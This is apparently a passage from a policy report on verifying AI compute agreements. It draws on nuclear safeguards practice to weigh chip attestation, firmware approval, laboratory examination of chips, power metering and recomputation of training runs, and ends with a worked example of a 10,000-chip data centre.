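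Much of this plan resembles nuclear inspection practice. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras like the IAEA's, escorts for inspectors, and destructive examination of randomly chosen devices. Inspectors could analyse secret data in a jointly guarded computing centre, where they would secure the equipment and the inspected side would control what left the building. This arrangement would serve as an information barrier. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker studied the nuclear precedent and expected states to accept less costly verification for AI because they gave its risks a fairly low priority at the time.

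The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) project would put the inspector's equipment next to the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds an AI chip and a separate "guarantee processor". If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases the key it uses to sign claims, much as the IAEA's electronic seals and newer cameras do. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers both hardware that manufacturers would build in and hardware that technicians would add later.

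*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements and how states might verify them. Its pessimistic technical and political assumptions were deliberate, according to IAPS, a policy institute whose staff contributed. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets.

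### Where chips differ from nuclear instruments

At a nuclear plant, the IAEA assumes its adversary is the operator, backed by its state. The parties involved with an AI chip have more divided interests. The cloud company holds the chips and has the most obvious reason to cheat. The chipmaker only supplied them, but it wants the cloud company to keep buying. The chipmaker also answers to a government, which could order it to help inspectors or deceive them.

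These interests make some kinds of cheating more likely than others. A chipmaker that built in a hidden function for one customer would risk its sales everywhere if someone found it. It would risk much less by being slow to revoke a leaked key or lenient about which old drivers it accepts. A foreign government may still worry more about the hidden function, because a state could demand one for its own purposes.

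One chip design also serves many customers. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. If all the chips of one design share a flaw, comparing them will not reveal it. But a thorough study of one model would cover every unit that matched the design, whereas the IAEA has to study many kinds of instrument, often made in small numbers.

Chips and computation are also harder to detect than nuclear material. Plutonium emits neutrons whatever its owner declares. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that AI chips are not radioactive, so border officials cannot easily detect them, and that people can copy model weights without the physical limits that apply to nuclear material. Computation uses electricity and produces heat and network traffic while it runs. Inspectors can measure a container of plutonium again later,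 but they can check a finished computation only if the company kept records.

A missing protection is also harder to add to a chip than to a plant. The conduit and authentication retrofits in nuclear plants were expensive, but workers could install them. Nobody can rewrite the permanent memory that holds a chip's first program, or rearrange its circuits. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million flawed GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that adding a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years, and that introducing new chips with stronger security would take two to five, including the time to replace the old stock.

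### Outside assessment of the chip

The IAEA does not authorise an instrument until someone other than its designers has studied how to defeat it. To apply the same rule to a chip, a regulator would need the chipmaker's circuit designs, firmware source code and samples. It would also have to choose the assessors, preferably from a country other than the chipmaker's, and pay them itself. Government laboratories and the few university and commercial groups that specialise in hardware security could do the work.

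A government could make assessment a condition of sale, as safety regulators do for other products. The technical difficulty is the size of the chip. Security specialists told Baker and colleagues that they would prefer a separate module used only for security, because it would be simpler to protect, but that leading AI chips lacked one. A small module would also be much easier to assess than a whole chip. The IAEA's newer camera similarly keeps everything sensitive in a sealed core.

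Past experience suggests assessors would find problems. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and related security features. Academics told Baker's team that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to test their products. But security can improve. The team also quotes a 2024 study by Aarne and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, which found that publicly known ways of breaking an iPhone's startup protections worked only on phones that had gone several years without an update.

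Assessment is probably the most practical first control, because it needs no change to existing chips. It would have to be quicker than the IAEA's authorisation procedure, which can take several years. By then the chipmaker might be selling a newer model that nobody outside the company had examined.

### Firmware approval and keys

A regulator could take over part of the chipmaker's control of firmware. It would read the source code, compile it, check that the result matched the chipmaker's program, and publish its own list of approved versions. This could begin with existing chips if the chipmaker disclosed the code. The regulator could then detect unapproved firmware but not stop a chip from running it. To prevent that, the chip's startup code would have to check for a second signature from the regulator, and that code may be impossible to change on chips already in use.

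Baker and colleagues describe another way to get reference values when the regulator distrusts the designer. The regulator and the inspected company could emulate a correct startup together, on equipment that protects the company's secrets, and record the resulting values.

Requiring approval first would delay urgent patches. The IAEA has the same problem with its instruments, but a delayed patch for a GPU could expose banks and hospitals as well as the inspected company. A regulator could let companies install emergency patches immediately and review the code within, say, 30 days. Until it finished the review, it would treat reports from those chips as weaker evidence.

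The regulator should vouch for a chip's public key, as an inspectorate does when it acts as certificate authority for a surveillance camera, but should not hold the private signing key. If it did, it could forge the chip's reports, and a company accused of cheating could claim that it had. Inspectors could visit a data centre, record the public key of each chip they saw and compare later reports with that record. This is feasible now and would stop the chipmaker from inventing chips later, but it would not help if someone at the factory had kept a copy of a chip's private key.

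To close that gap, the key would have to be generated somewhere the regulator could watch, which could be in the factory with inspectors present or in a separate device such as the flexHEG guarantee processor. The separate device seems more practical, since the regulator could choose its supplier. But it would authenticate only what it could observe of the chip, just as an EDAS box authenticates only what an operator's scale sends over the cable.

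Some plans would also give the outside party control over the chip. Under "offline licensing", which Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed in 2024, a chip would lose some of its functions unless it regularly received a new licence. Baker and colleagues warn that states could use such a feature against each other and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. For verification alone, it would be better to follow EDAS, whose designers made sure that inspectors could not use it to control the operator's instrument. The Chinese government would also be more likely to accept a device that can only observe.

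### Taking chips to a laboratory

Inspectors could remove randomly chosen chips from the racks, install replacements and take the originals away for destructive examination. Technicians would remove each chip's layers one at a time, photograph them with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the chipmaker's design. They would then have to check that the design itself contained no hidden function. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, but Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by stripping a different copy down to each layer and scanning the copies in parallel. Technicians could also examine only the part that handles security.

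Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about detecting undeclared circuits than Kowitt and colleagues, who doubted that current techniques could rule them out even in much older chips. Companies already take chips apart to investigate failures and patent disputes, and comparing a chip with a disclosed design is easier than working out its purpose from scratch. But the two positions are closer than they look, because Baker and colleagues still list the comparison as an open research problem. It would also require a design that chipmakers normally keep secret.

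Random removal would be most useful against the cloud company, which might have altered or replaced some of its chips. It would be much less useful against the chipmaker, because any function the chipmaker hid would be in every unit. A regulator that mainly distrusts the chipmaker should therefore spend its money on a long study of a few chips.

### Tapping the network and measuring the power

Secure branching would also work for a data centre in principle, but the tap would have to handle far more data. The line into an EDAS box might carry 9,600 bits a second. Baker and colleagues put the links between AI servers at around 100 gigabytes a second, about 80 million times faster. A complete copy would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so the tap would have to keep random samples or analyse the data as it passed. Links between individual chips are roughly ten times faster still and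 often use proprietary technology. If the company encrypts the traffic, inspectors also need access to the keys, even if only on equipment the company can supervise.

A tap at the edge of the data centre would be simpler. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that calculates a fingerprint of all data entering or leaving. The company keeps the original data, and a separate computing cluster can later replay the inputs and check that they produce the recorded outputs. The regulator does not have to trust the company's chips. The tap prevents the results of covert work from leaving the building, but it does not directly prevent the work itself, and it has to cover every link to the outside. Other measures would be needed to stop hidden transmitters, and guards would have to stop people from carrying drives out.

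Power sensors are less intrusive. They sit on the electricity supply, so their readings need not pass through the company's chips or software. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the share of computation that could be hidden, given a power record. Every operation uses energy, so the total energy limits the total work, whatever kind of work it was. The paper treats power much as inspectors treat the balance of uranium in a plant.

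Other researchers are trying to tell what kind of work a chip is doing. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) measured an NVIDIA H200 GPU. The published five-second recordings cover 17 open models and 25 other kinds of computing. They include 930 genuine recordings and 680 adversarial ones, since an inspected company might shape its power use to look innocent. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses the related task of checking a company's declared work against the current its GPUs draw. It cites recordings of GPUs training a model when they were supposed to be serving customers. Tests on one type of GPU are a sensible start, but conditions would be quite different in a data centre with thousands of chips and an operator who has had months to practise evasion.

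A regulator could install a meter for each rack fairly soon. A sensor for every AI chip in the world's data centres would be more precise, but Baker and colleagues point out that this would take millions of devices. More precise readings can also reveal more about a company's models. Researchers have used a GPU's magnetic emissions to work out the structure of the model it was running, so companies may accept a rack meter but refuse a sensor on each chip.

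### Recomputing a sample of the work

A known test workload can show whether a chip performs as fast as its maker advertises, which inspectors need to know before they can judge how much work it could have done. But a company that recognises the test can follow the rules until the test ends. A regulator could disguise its tests by buying computing time through an ordinary customer account, though that would reveal little about work the company did for itself.

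Checking work after the company has declared it would be more useful. Suppose a company trains a model over 90 days and saves the weights every hour, which gives 2,160 segments. It commits to the records before learning which segments inspectors will choose. The inspectors select one, load its starting weights, run the declared code on the declared data and compare the result with the next saved version. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they remeasure randomly chosen containers, but they cannot rerun a fuel plant's past operations.

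Baker and colleagues describe two conditions that the result must meet. The declared work must produce the recorded weights, and faking a convincing record must be no easier than doing the work. The second condition is harder to satisfy. For example, a company could hide the desired weights in its "training data" and write code that copies them into the model. Inspectors who ran that code would get a perfect match. Possible defences include starting from weights that the company can prove were random, putting the data in a random order, and testing whether each saved version of the model has memorised the data it was just trained on. Researchers have done only limited tests of these defences.

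A cheat could also join pieces of two training runs. Every segment would be genuine except the one containing the join. If inspectors rechecked 50 of the 2,160 segments, they would have only about a 2 per cent chance of including that one. They would need a test that takes less compute, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights, so that they could run it on every segment.

An honest computation may not give exactly the same result when it is rerun. *DiFR* (2025) explains that computers round numbers as they go, so the order of additions affects the answer. If a machine keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. The order can depend on how busy the server is. A rerun can match exactly if it uses special software and the model, program and type of device are all fixed. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that the same input can give different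 outputs on different GPUs, and that small discrepancies can build up over a training run.

If inspectors use the same chip model as the company, they can match its results exactly, but both machines may share a hidden function. Using another maker's chip makes the check more independent, but inspectors then have to allow a margin of error that a cheat could exploit. *Hawkeye* attempts to reproduce the GPU's rounding behaviour, which could ease the problem if it can be done on another maker's hardware. Emulating the whole chip would be too slow for anything but a tiny sample, since one specialist told Baker and colleagues that it takes about 10,000 times as much computation as running the work normally.

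Recomputation would be practical first for customer requests, which inspectors could rerun individually. To check training, inspectors would need a small computing centre of their own and access to some of the company's most valuable data.

### A second inspectorate

A second inspectorate for chips would need its own staff and sensors, and access to the original evidence. It should also answer to different people from the first. If one inspectorate kept its own record of chip keys and the other measured power use, a cheat would have to deceive both.

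Allied governments could set this up fairly easily. Rivals would find it harder but gain more from it. Baker and colleagues suggest that a smaller country with limited intelligence services might trust the United States to look for Chinese violations, and China to look for American ones. ABACC's inspections benefit from a similar rivalry between Argentina and Brazil.

National intelligence agencies can also find things that inspectors miss, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. Large AI projects also employ many people who might report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini models. Evidence from whistleblowers and intelligence agencies doesn't depend on the chip being trustworthy. But these sources may become less useful as AI does more of the engineering and companies need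 fewer people to build a model.

### Three grades of chip report

Under the IAEA's approach, a regulator could accept chip evidence fully, accept it with compensating measures, or use it only to check consistency. The regulator would struggle to accept any current GPU report fully while the chipmaker controls the keys, the design and the reference values.

Inspectors can trust some parts of an attestation report more than others. If they have recorded a chip's key in person and seen the chip answer a fresh challenge, they can rely on its identity with some confidence. Until outsiders have assessed the startup code, inspectors might use the firmware measurement only for consistency checks. They would use NVIDIA's location and maintenance records the same way, and a mismatch between those records and a company's inventory would be a good reason to visit.

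### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make perhaps the best case against comparing AI to nuclear technology in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, used mostly for ordinary business, whereas the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is the bomb. AI also has no input as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. Smugglers have moved advanced chips to China despite export controls, and better algorithms can reduce the number of chips a developer needs. A slightly better AI model is usually only slightly more useful, whereas even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position.

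*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as the people they inspect, but that nobody has an equivalent measurement of what an AI system can do. An inspector may need to be as capable as the system to judge its abilities.

These are strong reasons not to copy the non-proliferation system, but weaker reasons to ignore how inspectors test equipment they do not control. A regulator that receives a signed report from someone else's device has to ask who made the device, who could have changed it and how to check it, whether it weighs uranium or runs software. Horowitz and Kahn would prefer to build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, but regulators in those fields also have to decide when to believe a manufacturer.

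Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws the same line, calling the analogy methodological and not strategic. Panda and McKeon (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, are critical of nuclear comparisons in general but consider verification one of the places where they help. They add that people in AI often confuse IAEA safeguards, which are meant to detect misuse of civilian programmes, with arms control, in which states check each other's weapons. A national regulator inspecting a cloud company is closer to the IAEA's situation, while a US-Chinese agreement would be closer to arms control, and both sides would have more secrets to protect.

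The reply only partly answers the objection. If developers can soon build dangerous systems with a few hundred chips, even excellent evidence about large data centres will not show whether they are doing so. Political leaders also have to decide how much doubt to accept. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. No seismologist could have calculated the right number, and the treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests. Daley expects AI to make such bargains harder, because better analysis lets inspectors detect more cheating but also infer more secrets from the same data.

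### A case with 10,000 accelerators

Suppose a law requires companies to declare any training run of more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A cloud company declares that it has 10,000 AI chips in one building and that for 90 days it used them only to serve customers. The regulator sends each chip a fresh random number and receives 10,000 valid reports.

| Claim | With the chipmaker's evidence alone | With added controls |
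|---|---|---|
| 10,000 certified keys recently signed reports | Defensible | No further control needed |
| Each key belongs to a chip in the building | Not defensible | Inspectors test a random sample on site |
| The chips ran the firmware they reported | Only on the chipmaker's word | Outside assessment, regulator-approved firmware and laboratory examination |
| The declared work took place | Not defensible | Inspectors recompute random samples |
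| The building hid no training run above the limit | Not defensible | Power measurements and recomputation |
| The company has no other large cluster | Not defensible | Supply records, searches, informants and a second inspectorate |

To test whether the chips are in the building, inspectors choose rack positions at random. They disconnect each server from the network, attach their own computer and challenge the chip directly, so that a chip elsewhere cannot respond. If 500 of the 10,000 keys belong to chips in another building, testing 59 positions gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only ten are missing, the same test has about a 6 per cent chance of finding at least one. The regulator could therefore defend the claim that nearly all the chips are present, but not that all of them are.

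Checking the firmware claim is more expensive. If the company has altered 1 per cent of the 10,000 chips, inspectors have to take about 295 to a laboratory for a 95 per cent chance of including an altered one. At $30,000 each, the replacements alone would cost almost $9 million. Replacing 20 chips would cost $600,000, but a sample that size would give only an 18 per cent chance. If the chipmaker has put the same hidden function in every chip, inspectors need only one to have a sample that contains it, and detection depends on whether the laboratory can recognise it. The regulator could say that the chips it examined matched a design in which outside assessors had found no hidden function, which is a narrower claim than saying there was none.

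To check the declared work, inspectors rerun a random sample of the company's records. If the company invented a tenth of the records to cover time spent on something else, a sample of 29 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false record. This assumes that inspectors can recognise a false record when they rerun it. The company could also do undeclared work without recording it, and rerunning the records would never reveal that work.

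Power measurements address that possibility. Suppose each chip draws 700 watts under full load, so that the cluster draws 7 megawatts, and that inspectors can account for the energy to within 5 per cent. The unexplained part could be as much as 350 kilowatts, enough for 500 chips. If a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the most that 500 could do in 90 days is

500 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

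That is less than a sixth of the legal limit. Even if the company used less precise arithmetic to get four times as many operations from the same energy, it would stay below the limit. The recomputed samples test whether the declared work explains the rest of the energy. With both results, the regulator can defend the claim that the building hid no run above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but it can't rule out that someone trained a smaller model there. If the company could combine the hidden capacity of seven such buildings, it could exceed the limit while staying within the margin of error in each.

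None of these measurements would change if the company had another 10,000 chips in an undeclared warehouse. The chipmaker's sales records might reveal them, but the regulator would again be relying on the chipmaker. The regulator could compare those records with figures from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. If TSMC had made 200,000 chips of that model and the chipmaker could account for only 190,000, the regulator would know to look for 10,000. A second inspectorate, with its own informants and customs records, might know where to look for them.
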